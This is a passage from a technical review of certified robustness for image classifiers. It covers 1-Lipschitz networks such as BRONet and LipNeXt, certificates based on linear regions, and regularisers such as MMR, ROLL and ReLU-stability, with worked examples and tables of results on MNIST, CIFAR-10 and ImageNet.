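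Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced globally robust networks, another defence of this kind, in 2021. The method estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and adds a Lipschitz term to the loss to widen the gap between the true class's score and the runner-up's.

On a small network trained without regularisation, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 39.9 times the true global constant. Using the global constant instead of the local one shrank the certificate by a further factor of 1.13, and the local certificate fell short of the distance found by an attack by a factor of 1.82. Together, these factors make the certificate roughly 80 times smaller than the attack distance. The comparison takes the steepest gradients found by a search as the true constants, so the first factor may be overstated. Even so, nearly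 all the loss came from multiplying the layers' constants, and little from using one constant for all inputs. Some of what Hein and Andriushchenko gained with their local bound may therefore have come from avoiding the product.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound because different layers stretch different directions. For example, if one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 3 and the product is 9. But the two layers cancel, so the true constant is 1. With five such pairs, the product is 9⁵, or 59,049, and the true constant is still 1.

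Numerical Lipschitz bounds on standard pretrained networks are still vacuous, according to Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.

### Layers that cannot stretch

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would equal the network's true constant if every layer preserved every distance. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances because they only rotate or reflect their input. All their singular values are 1, so a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks therefore build the layers from orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices. The certified l2 radius is then the logit margin divided by √2, which takes one forward pass to compute.

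One way to get such a matrix is to compute it from unconstrained weights. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

$$W=I-2V(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1}V^{\mathsf T}$$

If V is a single column, W reflects the input, flipping its component along V and leaving the rest unchanged. With more columns, W flips every direction they span. Training adjusts V freely, and W is orthogonal for any V. Lai and colleagues call their network BRONet.

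The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it shrinks many distances because it sets all negative values to zero. The real slope then drops below 1 while the bound stays at 1, which weakens the certificate. Most 1-Lipschitz networks use MaxMin, which takes its inputs in pairs and outputs the larger and then the smaller of each pair, so it reorders values without discarding any.

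There is still a gap between certified accuracy (100% minus certified error) and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a mid-sized BRONet had a certified accuracy of 69.9% at an l2 radius of 36/255, and 76.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%. True robust accuracy lies between the two figures, so the uncertainty grows from about 6 points to 22 as the radius triples.

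A valid bound can also be used to detect attacks. If an attack changes the class of a correctly classified image by moving it at most ε, the new class can lead by at most √2·L·ε, because it was behind on the original image. A system that rejects every input with a lead no larger than this will reject every successful attack within ε, along with every clean image that lacks a certificate at that radius. Zhang and colleagues built detectors on this idea, but for ordinary networks they replace the global bound with a local estimate, which guarantees rejection only for some attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network at an l2 radius of 0.5, one of these detectors wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images, which fell to 32.2% after adversarial training had widened the margins.

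### What the loss should ask of a limited network

With L fixed at 1, training can enlarge the certified radius only by increasing the logit margin. According to earlier work that Lai and colleagues build on, ordinary cross-entropy does this poorly. That work therefore subtracted a multiple of the logit margin from the loss for every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues find several faults in this margin term. It switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified. Its gradient with respect to the probability of the true class grows without limit as that probability approaches 1, so images that are already safe can dominate the batch. It also tends to reduce clean accuracy as it increases the margin.

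Their main objection is that a Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin. The argument uses a ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified image, falls in a straight line as the logit margin grows, and reaches 0 at a margin of τ. Let $\hat R$ be the average ramp loss on n training images and $P_e$ the error rate on new ones. With probability 1 − η,

$$\hat R\ \ge\ P_e-2\,\mathfrak R-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}},\qquad \mathfrak R\ \le\ \frac{L}{\tau}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i\|$$

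Here $\mathfrak R$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. A small $L$ limits this complexity. If the complexity is low and the network misclassifies many new images, then many training images must have small margins.

This is weak as a proof. The inequality is informative only if $\mathfrak R$ is below one half. For L = τ = 1, the stated bound on $\mathfrak R$ is the average l2 norm of an image, which is well above ten for CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values. So the theorem doesn't show that $\mathfrak R$ is below one half for real Lipschitz networks. The experiments are better evidence, because no training image got a logit margin above 2, even when Lai and colleagues gave the margin term more weight.

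The distance between images of different classes also limits their margins, whatever the network's capacity. If two such images are l2 distance d apart, the lead of one class over the other in a 1-Lipschitz network can change by at most √2·d between them, so the two images' logit margins add up to at most √2·d.

The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues asks for a moderate margin everywhere and then eases off:

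$$\mathcal L=-T\,(1-p_t)^{\beta}\log p_t,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z-\xi y}{T}\right)$$

Here z is the vector of logits, y is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $p_t$ is the resulting probability of the true class. The offset ξ = 2 is subtracted from the true class's logit, which must therefore exceed another class's logit by 2 for the two classes to have equal probability. The temperature T = 0.75 enlarges the differences between the logits. The factor $(1-p_t)^\beta$, with β = 5, shrinks the loss as the true class's lead grows.

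With two classes, the loss falls by 1.30 per unit of extra lead when the classes are level, by 0.75 at a lead of 1, and by 0.07 at a lead of 2. Without the fading factor, this rate would drop only from 0.93 to 0.50 over the same range, and training would keep pushing up the lead on images that are already safe.

The loss mostly helped in tests. The table compares it with cross-entropy on a light network, and with the loss otherwise used for BRONet on two larger networks. Figures are percentages, and radii are in the l2 norm.

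| Network and data | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvNet, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.2 |
| | Logit annealing | 76.9 | 63.4 | 32.6 |
| BRONet (68M parameters), CIFAR-10 | Usual | 81.0 | 70.2 | 43.0 |
| | Logit annealing | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| BRONet (86M parameters), ImageNet | Usual | 48.8 | 36.4 | 17.5 |
| | Logit annealing | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |

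The gain on ImageNet and the near-tie on CIFAR-10 fit the capacity argument, since limited capacity should matter more on the harder dataset. Annealing's contribution is less clear. When Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and at 108/255 it was highest with the weakest annealing. They did not try β = 0, which would have left only the offset and the temperature. Those two settings, adapted from an earlier loss, may explain much of the improvement.

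### Networks with billions of parameters

Until recently, 1-Lipschitz networks were small, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attribute this to the computation needed to keep the matrices orthogonal, and they change two things.

An orthogonal matrix can be trained directly instead of being computed from free weights. An ordinary gradient step would make it non-orthogonal, so each step multiplies the matrix by a rotation small enough to approximate with a few terms of a power series. The approximation errors add up slowly, and once per epoch the trainer replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

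LipNeXt also drops convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. So LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. For the loss, LipNeXt uses an earlier method instead of logit annealing. Like Lipschitz-margin training, this method raises the rival logits during training.

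On CIFAR-10, without extra training images, the certified accuracies at three l2 radii are:

| Network | Parameters | Clean (%) | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

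At equal size, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. The older AOL and SLL still lead at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is 8 to 10 points lower than that of the smaller LipNeXt. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improves the first two columns of accuracies and worsens the last two, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images added to the training set, a 512M LipNeXt reached 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. BRONet, also trained with synthetic images, reached 78.3% and 54.5%.

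ImageNet is the harder test. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 35.0 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 41.2 | 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained on the same data, but only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet trained with synthetic images. At radius 1, it leads by 8.2 points over a network with about a fortieth of the parameters, so the comparison can't show whether the lead comes from LipNeXt's design or its size. Training for a larger radius also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network trained for radius 1 classified 41.0% of them correctly, compared with 57.0% for the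 one trained for 36/255.

Making a LipNeXt model larger does improve its certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplied its parameters by about 16. Certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers gave no improvement.

Differences of half a point deserve some suspicion. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 points for accuracy, but 28.9 points for the share of images certified at an l∞ radius of 0.007. Le and Cao list the BRONet and LipNeXt papers among eleven that report gains without confidence intervals. Their result applies only loosely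 here, because they tested ordinarily trained networks at a radius where certificates were about to fail. A network trained on its own certificate probably varies much less between seeds, and Lai and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs.

All these certificates are for l2, and they give weak guarantees for l∞. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by ε produces a change of l2 length √3,072·ε, or about 55ε, so an l2 certificate of 108/255 covers l∞ changes only up to 1.95/255. BRONet's certified accuracy of 42.5% at that l2 radius therefore also holds for l∞ at just under 2/255. STAPS, which is trained for l∞ certificates, reaches 62.7% at 2/255 with similar clean accuracy. Under actual l∞ attacks at 2/255, however, BRONet's accuracy was 68.8% and STAPS's was 65.9%. If those attacks were equally strong against both, BRONet's lower certified accuracy is due mainly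 to the looseness of its proof.

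## Linear regions and the maximum margin regulariser

A Lipschitz certificate has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. In a ReLU network, however, the slope is constant within each linear region, so the formula for a linear classifier gives the distance to the decision boundary inside the region that contains the image. The only other quantity needed for a proof is the distance from the image to the edge of its region. Croce and colleagues built a certificate from these two distances and designed a training penalty to increase both.

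### The affine function around an image

A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. For an image x, let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix that holds these ones and zeros for hidden layer l, and let $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ be the layer's weights and biases. As long as no unit switches, the ReLUs of layer l act like multiplication by the fixed matrix $\Sigma^{(l)}$, and the network is a chain of affine maps. Multiplying out the chain gives a matrix V and an offset a for every layer:

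$$V^{(1)}=W^{(1)},\qquad a^{(1)}=b^{(1)}$$

$$V^{(l+1)}=W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}V^{(l)},\qquad a^{(l+1)}=W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}a^{(l)}+b^{(l+1)}$$

For any input z with the same on/off pattern as x, the units of layer l receive $f^{(l)}(z)=V^{(l)}z+a^{(l)}$. Row j of $V^{(l)}$ is the gradient of unit j's input with respect to the pixels. With L hidden layers, $V^{(L+1)}$ and $a^{(L+1)}$ give the logits. Each hidden unit needs a row as long as z, so the matrices $V^{(l)}$ hold far more numbers than an ordinary forward pass produces.

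The region around x is the set of inputs at which every unit's input keeps its sign:

$$Q(x)=\Big\{z:\ \mathrm{sign}\big(f^{(l)}_j(x)\big)\,\big(V^{(l)}_j z+a^{(l)}_j\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } l,j\Big\}$$

Each inequality restricts the input to the side of a hyperplane that contains x. The intersection of these half-spaces is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, with at most one face per hidden unit.

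*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves by induction that these inequalities describe the right set. The proof is needed because V for a deeper layer is valid only while the earlier units keep their states. The inputs to the first layer's units are affine everywhere, so the first layer's inequalities are exact. For every z that satisfies them, $V^{(2)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ give the inputs to the second layer's units, so the second layer's inequalities are exact there too. The same argument applies to each subsequent layer up to the last hidden layer.

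Take an image with two pixels, x = (1, 0), and a network with one hidden layer of two units. The units' inputs are

$$h_1=3x_1+4x_2-1,\qquad h_2=-4x_1+3x_2+3$$

At x, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −1, so the first unit is on and the second is off. The linear region containing x is the set where h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 0. The lines h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0 are perpendicular, so this region is a quarter of the plane.

### The distance to the edge and the distance to the boundary

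The distance from x to a hyperplane is the size of the affine function at x divided by the dual norm of its gradient, by the same Hölder argument as for a linear classifier. The distance to the edge of the region is the smallest of these over all hidden units:

$$d_B(x)=\min_{l,j}\ \frac{\big|V^{(l)}_j x+a^{(l)}_j\big|}{\big\|V^{(l)}_j\big\|_q}$$

A hyperplane may lie partly or wholly outside the region, but the one nearest to x always forms part of the region's edge. Its closest point to x can't lie beyond any other hyperplane, because none of the others is nearer.

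In the example, each gradient has l2 norm 5. The first unit's hyperplane is 2/5 = 0.4 away and the second's is 1/5 = 0.2 away, so $d_B$ = 0.2. For an l∞ attacker, the dual norm of each gradient is 7, so $d_B$ is 1/7, or about 0.14.

Lee and colleagues found the l2 formula independently. For l1, they used the fact that the region is convex, so if every corner of an l1 ball around x has the same on/off pattern as x, every point in the ball does too. They found the largest such ball by binary search over the radius. An l1 ball in D dimensions has only 2D corners, but an l∞ ball has $2^D$, so they regarded l∞ as intractable. With the dual norm, neither case requires checking corners.

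For the decision boundary, let c be the class the network assigns to x. Within the region the lead of c over a rival s has the constant gradient $V^{(L+1)}_c-V^{(L+1)}_s$, so the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane is

$$d_D(x)=\min_{s\ne c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\big\|V^{(L+1)}_c-V^{(L+1)}_s\big\|_q}$$

This is the first-order estimate from Elsayed and colleagues' large-margin loss, applied to a ReLU network. Comparing it with $d_B$ shows when it is exact.

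### The theorem and its proof

Ignore for now the limits on pixel values. Croce and colleagues prove two statements about the smallest change that alters the decision:

- If $d_D(x)\le d_B(x)$, its length is exactly $d_D(x)$.
- If $d_B(x)\le d_D(x)$, its length is at least $d_B(x)$.

In the exact case, the ball of radius $d_D$ around x lies within the linear region, so the network equals its affine function throughout the ball. No decision hyperplane of that function is closer to x than $d_D$, so no change smaller than $d_D$ can make another class's score equal that of class c. The closest point on the nearest decision hyperplane is at distance $d_D$ and also lies in the region, so the network has a tie there and the bound is attained.

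In the other case, the ball of radius $d_B$ lies within the region and every decision hyperplane is at least $d_B$ away, so inside the ball the network is affine and class c keeps the highest score. Beyond the ball, some unit may switch, and the same affine function may no longer give the network's output.

*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives the same bound by considering two cases. An adversarial example inside the region is at least $d_D$ away, and one outside it is at least $d_B$ away because the path to it must cross the region's edge. The smaller distance is therefore always a valid certificate, which the paper calls the simplex certificate.

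To complete the example, let r₁ and r₂ be the outputs of the two hidden units, and suppose there is a single rival class.

| Lead over the rival | Lead at x | $d_D$ | $d_B$ | What the theorem proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ − 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | The input margin is exactly 0.1 |
| r₁ − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | The input margin is at least 0.2 |

In the second row the true margin is 0.3, because the lead doesn't depend on r₂ and so crossing its hyperplane changes nothing. But the theorem must also hold for networks where crossing it does matter. Suppose the lead is r₁ − 0.5 − 10r₂ instead. Within the region r₂ is zero, so the lead at x, its gradient and both distances are the same as before. Once the second unit switches on, the lead falls steeply and reaches zero at a distance of only 0.23. A weight larger than 10 can bring the margin as close to 0.2 as one likes, so a certificate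 based only on the region around x can't prove more than 0.2 here.

### Pixel limits and neighbouring regions

The theorem allows changes that produce invalid images. In the first row of the table, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is (−0.06, −0.08), which makes the second pixel negative. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the lead only by darkening the first pixel, at a rate of 3 per unit of change. The boundary is then 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 away instead of 0.1. The nearest point on the region's edge is a valid image, so $d_B$ stays at 0.2. Because 0.17 is less than 0.2, it is the exact margin.

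When pixel values must stay within limits, the distance to a hyperplane has no closed formula. Croce and colleagues compute it quickly by solving a convex problem in a single variable. They don't have to solve it for every hyperplane, because pixel limits can only lengthen a distance. They sort the hyperplanes by unrestricted distance and work outwards, stopping when the shortest restricted distance found so far is below the next unrestricted one. Accounting for pixel limits raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

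The search can also continue beyond the edge of the linear region. When $d_B$ is smaller than $d_D$, $d_B$ is a lower bound on the margin and $d_D$ is often an upper bound. The procedure crosses the nearest hyperplane, flips the corresponding unit's entry in Σ, and recomputes V and a for the region on the other side. If the decision boundary is closer to x there, the upper bound falls, and the next hyperplane out gives a new lower bound.

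Without pixel limits, the initial bounds on the distance to the decision boundary are 0.2 and 0.3 for the lead r₁ − 0.5 − 10r₂. Past the second unit's hyperplane, the decision boundary is 0.23 from the input. The next hyperplane, which belongs to the first unit, is 0.4 away, so no other region can contain a closer boundary point and 0.23 is the exact distance.

Croce and colleagues stop after at most five neighbouring regions. GeoCert, the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, keeps growing the ball across regions until it finds the largest ball in which the decision doesn't change. A large network can have a great many regions near an image, so exploring them is useful mainly when they are wide.

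### The penalty

After ordinary training they are usually tiny. In a four-layer MNIST network that Lee and colleagues trained, the median l2 distance from a test image to the edge of its region was 0.0006. A certificate of that size is worthless. The maximum margin regulariser (MMR) of Croce and colleagues therefore adds a penalty to the loss whenever either distance is too short:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x)=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big)$$

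The thresholds $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ set the distances at which the penalties end. The bar marks a signed version of $d_D$, which uses the true class y in place of the predicted class c:

$$\bar d_D(x)=\min_{s\ne y}\ \frac{f_y(x)-f_s(x)}{\big\|V^{(L+1)}_y-V^{(L+1)}_s\big\|_q}$$

The signed distance is negative for a misclassified image, so the image always incurs a decision penalty above 1. Without the sign, training would also push the boundary away from misclassified images and entrench the mistakes.

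With both thresholds at 0.25, the region term in the example is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2 for either lead. With the lead r₁ − 1.5, the decision term adds 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6, for a total of 0.8. With the lead r₁ − 0.5, the decision boundary is 0.3 away, past the threshold, so the decision term is zero and the total is 0.2. If the lead were r₁ − 2.5, the image would be on the wrong side of the decision boundary by 0.1, so the decision term would be 1 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.4 and the total 1.6.

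The two thresholds can differ. If $\gamma_D$ is smaller than $\gamma_B$, training emphasises widening the region more, and the theorem gives the exact margin for more images. Leaving out the region term shortened the certified distances in every comparison by Croce and colleagues.

### Moving more than one hyperplane

As written, the penalty depends on one region hyperplane and one decision hyperplane per image. The others receive no push until they become the nearest. That is slow in a network with a thousand units, so Croce and colleagues average over several:

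$$\mathrm{kMMR}(x)=\frac1{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B^{\,i}(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\frac1{k_D}\sum_{i=1}^{k_D}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D^{\,i}(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big)$$

Here $d_B^{\,i}$ is the distance to the i-th closest region hyperplane, and $\bar d_D^{\,i}$ is the corresponding distance for the decision hyperplanes. Some of the farther region hyperplanes may not touch the region, but they can still bound a neighbouring one.

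One training step for a batch of images then goes like this:

1. Run the network forward, record which units are on, and compute V and a for every layer.
2. Divide the size of each hidden unit's input by the dual norm of its row of V. Keep the $k_B$ smallest results.
3. Divide the true class's lead over each rival by the dual norm of the corresponding difference between rows. Keep the $k_D$ smallest.
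4. Add λ times the resulting penalty to the cross-entropy, and update the weights.

Over the 100 epochs of training, the number of region hyperplanes, $k_B$, falls linearly from 10% of the hidden units to 2%. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, that is about 102 hyperplanes per image at the start and 20 at the end. Early in training the penalty pushes many hyperplanes away from each image, and later it concentrates on those that determine the certificate. Croce and colleagues set $k_D$ to the number of classes, so the penalty includes the decision boundaries with all other classes.

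The penalty weight rises linearly from λ/10 to λ over the first ten epochs. Both schedules made training more stable. The rising weight probably helps because a network can satisfy a large initial penalty by making all its hidden units nearly constant, before it has learned to tell the classes apart.

They chose λ and the thresholds by a grid search for each dataset and architecture. The best values of $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius ε they wanted to certify, or 0.15 to 0.2 for an l∞ radius of 0.1. They don't explain why the thresholds exceed ε, but the excess plausibly helps certify new images. The hinge penalty is zero once a training image reaches the threshold, so a threshold of exactly ε would leave many training images barely certified, and new images tend to have smaller margins than training images.

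MMR can also be combined with adversarial training, using PGD examples for half of each batch and clean images for the other half. Training on the PGD examples lowers the loss at points the attack can find, which may lie outside the image's linear region, while the MMR penalty makes the network's robustness easier to prove.

### Why the penalty removes unstable units

Hidden units switch on or off at the hyperplanes that bound a region. If $d_B$ is greater than ε, no unit switches within the ball, so every unit is stable. A complete verifier then has no cases to split, and its mixed integer program becomes a linear program. In the example, the second unit is stable for an l∞ attacker up to a radius of 1/7 and the first up to 2/7, so at a radius of 0.2 only the second is undecided.

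Regions rarely become wide enough to contain the whole ball, but the penalty helps well before that. Each hyperplane that moves farther than ε from the input usually removes one unstable unit, which shortens complete verification. Another verifier can therefore benefit even when the radius certified by $d_B$ is too small to be useful. Croce and colleagues used other verifiers for their main tests because the bounds from their own theorem were somewhat weaker.

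A unit is guaranteed to switch at its computed hyperplane only if it is in the first hidden layer. If r₁ − 0.5 − 10r₂ is the input to a unit in the second hidden layer, that unit's hyperplane, computed from V at x, is 0.3 away, but the unit switches off at 0.23 because an earlier unit switches on before then. With ε = 0.25, the deeper unit would look stable but wouldn't be. This is another reason to penalise many hyperplanes at once, since pushing the earlier unit's hyperplane past ε makes the calculation for the deeper unit correct.

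Even a unit that never switches can slow the verifier down, if the bounds on its input are too loose to prove it stable.

### Wider regions for stable gradients

Lee and colleagues wanted wide linear regions for another purpose, to make explanations of a classifier's decisions more stable. People often explain a decision by the gradient at the image, which shows the pixels that matter most. This explanation is of little use if a tiny change to the image completely changes the gradient. Inside a linear region the gradient is constant, but it can still be large, in which case the decision boundary may be close however wide the region is.

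Their first objective is close to MMR's region term. It rewards the distance to the nearest hyperplane directly, with no threshold:

$$L(\theta,x,y)-\lambda\,\min_{l,j}\frac{|f^{(l)}_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f^{(l)}_j(x)\|_2}$$

They found this hard to optimise. The objective acts on only one unit per image, and the reward can grow without limit as the gradient in the denominator shrinks. The hinge in MMR avoids the second problem because the reward stops growing once the distance reaches $\gamma_B$.

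Lee and colleagues instead separated the numerator from the denominator. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's function unchanged. So one can require every unit's input to have a size of at least 1 on the training images, provided that none is exactly zero. The distance to a hyperplane is then at least 1 divided by the norm of the gradient, and a smaller gradient guarantees a longer distance. Turning the requirement into a soft penalty gives, for each unit,

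$$\|\nabla_x f^{(l)}_j(x)\|_2^2+C\max\big(0,\,1-|f^{(l)}_j(x)|\big)$$

This has the same form as a support vector machine's loss, which trains a linear classifier to maximise its distance to the training points. The full method, ROLL (robust local linearity), averages the penalty over the units where it is largest. The MNIST networks that Lee and colleagues selected averaged over all units, whereas MMR ends up averaging over the nearest 2%.

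ROLL raised the median l2 distance to the region's edge on MNIST from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.030 with a loss of one percentage point. The larger distance is fifty times the original but, if the pixel scales are the same, only a tenth of the l2 radius of 0.3 at which Croce and colleagues tested MNIST networks. In the network with the widest regions, some regions contained images of different digits, such as a 1 and a 7. A decision boundary passed between these images inside the region, and the ROLL penalty does not push it away from either.

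### Centring the image in its region

*Provable Robustness by Geometric Regularization of ReLU Networks* proposes a penalty on the distance from each image to the analytic centre of its polytope. The analytic centre is the point z that maximises the product of the slacks in the region's inequalities, or equivalently

$$\sum_{l,j}\log\big|V^{(l)}_j z+a^{(l)}_j\big|$$

over the inside of the region. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity at every face, so the centre stays clear of all of them. Unlike $d_B$, which depends on the nearest face alone, it responds smoothly to the position of every hyperplane.

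The analytic centre can differ from the point farthest from the region's edge. Suppose the region is an interval from 0 to 1, with one unit switching at each end. The centre is at ½, where $d_B$ is largest. If a second unit also switches at 0, the centre moves to ⅔, where $d_B$ is only ⅓. Redundant hyperplanes, which don't touch the region, also shift the centre.

A more serious limitation is that an image can be perfectly centred in a very small region. In an interval of width 0.02, the penalty is zero at the midpoint, although the edges are only 0.01 away. Centring doesn't widen the region, so something else in the training has to. An unbounded region, such as the quarter-plane in the example, has no analytic centre. Adding the pixel limits as faces would bound it, but many pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0, which puts the image on those faces, so it could never be at the centre.

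### Penalising unstable units directly

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from the verifier's needs. A verifier counts a unit as stable when the lower and upper bounds on its input, l and u, have the same sign. Since the sign function has no useful gradient, they penalise each unit with a smooth substitute:

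$$-\tanh(1+u\,l)$$

This ReLU-stability loss is close to −1 for a clearly stable unit and close to 1 for a clearly unstable one. In the example, with an l∞ radius of 0.1, the second unit's input lies between −1.7 and −0.3, and the loss is −0.91. At a radius of 0.2, the input lies between −2.4 and 0.4, so the unit is unstable and the loss rises to −0.04. Because the curve flattens at both ends, the loss barely pushes a unit with bounds of −5 and 5 towards stability, and it mostly moves units that are already close to stable.

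The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. They remain valid when earlier units switch, so the penalty covers deeper units that MMR's can miss. However, interval arithmetic also marks some stable units as unstable. In the third layer of MNIST networks, it overestimated the number of unstable units by up to 128.5%. A tighter version reduced the overestimate to less than 36.8% but needs more memory and time.

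The stability loss does not involve the decision boundary, so Xiao and colleagues combine it with adversarial training, which makes the network robust. They also make the weights sparse by applying an l1 penalty and deleting small weights. For an adversarially trained network without sparse weights, the verifier could certify only 19% of the first 100 MNIST test images, with an hour per image. With sparse weights, it certified 89% of the full test set, with two minutes per image. Adding the stability loss then made verification 4 to 13 times faster. Croce and colleagues also observed sparse filters in their MMR networks, so stable units may not be the only reason those networks are easy to verify.

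ROLL and the ReLU-stability loss both depend on the scale of a unit's input, which can change without affecting the network's function. MMR avoids this weakness. Suppose training halves the incoming weights and bias of the second unit in the example and doubles its outgoing weights. The table shows each penalty on this unit, with C = 1 for ROLL, an l∞ radius of 0.2 for the stability loss and an l2 threshold of 0.25 for MMR.

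| Second unit | l2 distance to its hyperplane | MMR region term | ROLL | ReLU-stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25 | −0.04 |
| Rescaled | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.75 | −0.64 |

The hyperplane hasn't moved and the unit is as unstable as before, but two of the three penalties have dropped sharply. Gradient descent can lower the penalties this way, so a falling penalty doesn't by itself show that regions are wider or that fewer units are unstable. In practice this effect can't explain everything, because Lee and colleagues measured longer distances after training and Xiao and colleagues measured faster verification. MMR divides each unit's input by the norm of its gradient, which cancels the scale, so its region term falls only when a hyperplane moves away from the image.

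## What widening linear regions achieved in tests

Croce and colleagues tested MMR in 2019 on four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The networks were small. The main one had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units, for a total of 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST. Two others were fully connected, one with 1,024 hidden units in a single layer and the other with 1,024 spread over ten layers.

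To measure the error under attack, they combined PGD, a second attack that searches linear regions, and the adversarial examples the MIP verifier found. For the certified error, they counted an image as certified if either of two verifiers could prove it safe. One was the complete MIP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, limited to 120 seconds per image. The other was Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's incomplete verifier, which computes a linear outer bound on everything the network can output for inputs within the radius. Wong and Kolter's training method, KW, minimises a loss on the same bound and was MMR's main competitor.

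The l∞ robustness figures cover the first 1,000 test images. For l2, the MIP verifier timed out on almost every image, so Croce and colleagues used only the incomplete verifier, on the full test sets.

### Results for l∞

The table gives error rates in per cent for the convolutional network, at radius 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The row for ReLU stability comes from Xiao and colleagues, who used the same architecture but measured robustness on the full test sets.

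| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST attack | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attack | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 | 74.0 | 100 | 24.63 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.82 | 3.0 | 100 | 27.04 | 52.5 | 88.5 |
| KW | 1.26 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 38.91 | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| ReLU stability | 1.32 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 38.88 | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| MMR | 1.65 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 34.61 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
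| MMR + adversarial | 1.19 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 35.38 | 47.9 | 54.2 |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had the lowest error under attack, but the verifiers couldn't certify any image as robust. For the network trained with MMR alone, they could determine whether each image was robust, and the robust error was 6.0%, twice the adversarially trained network's error under attack. Training with both methods gave a robust error of exactly 3.6%.

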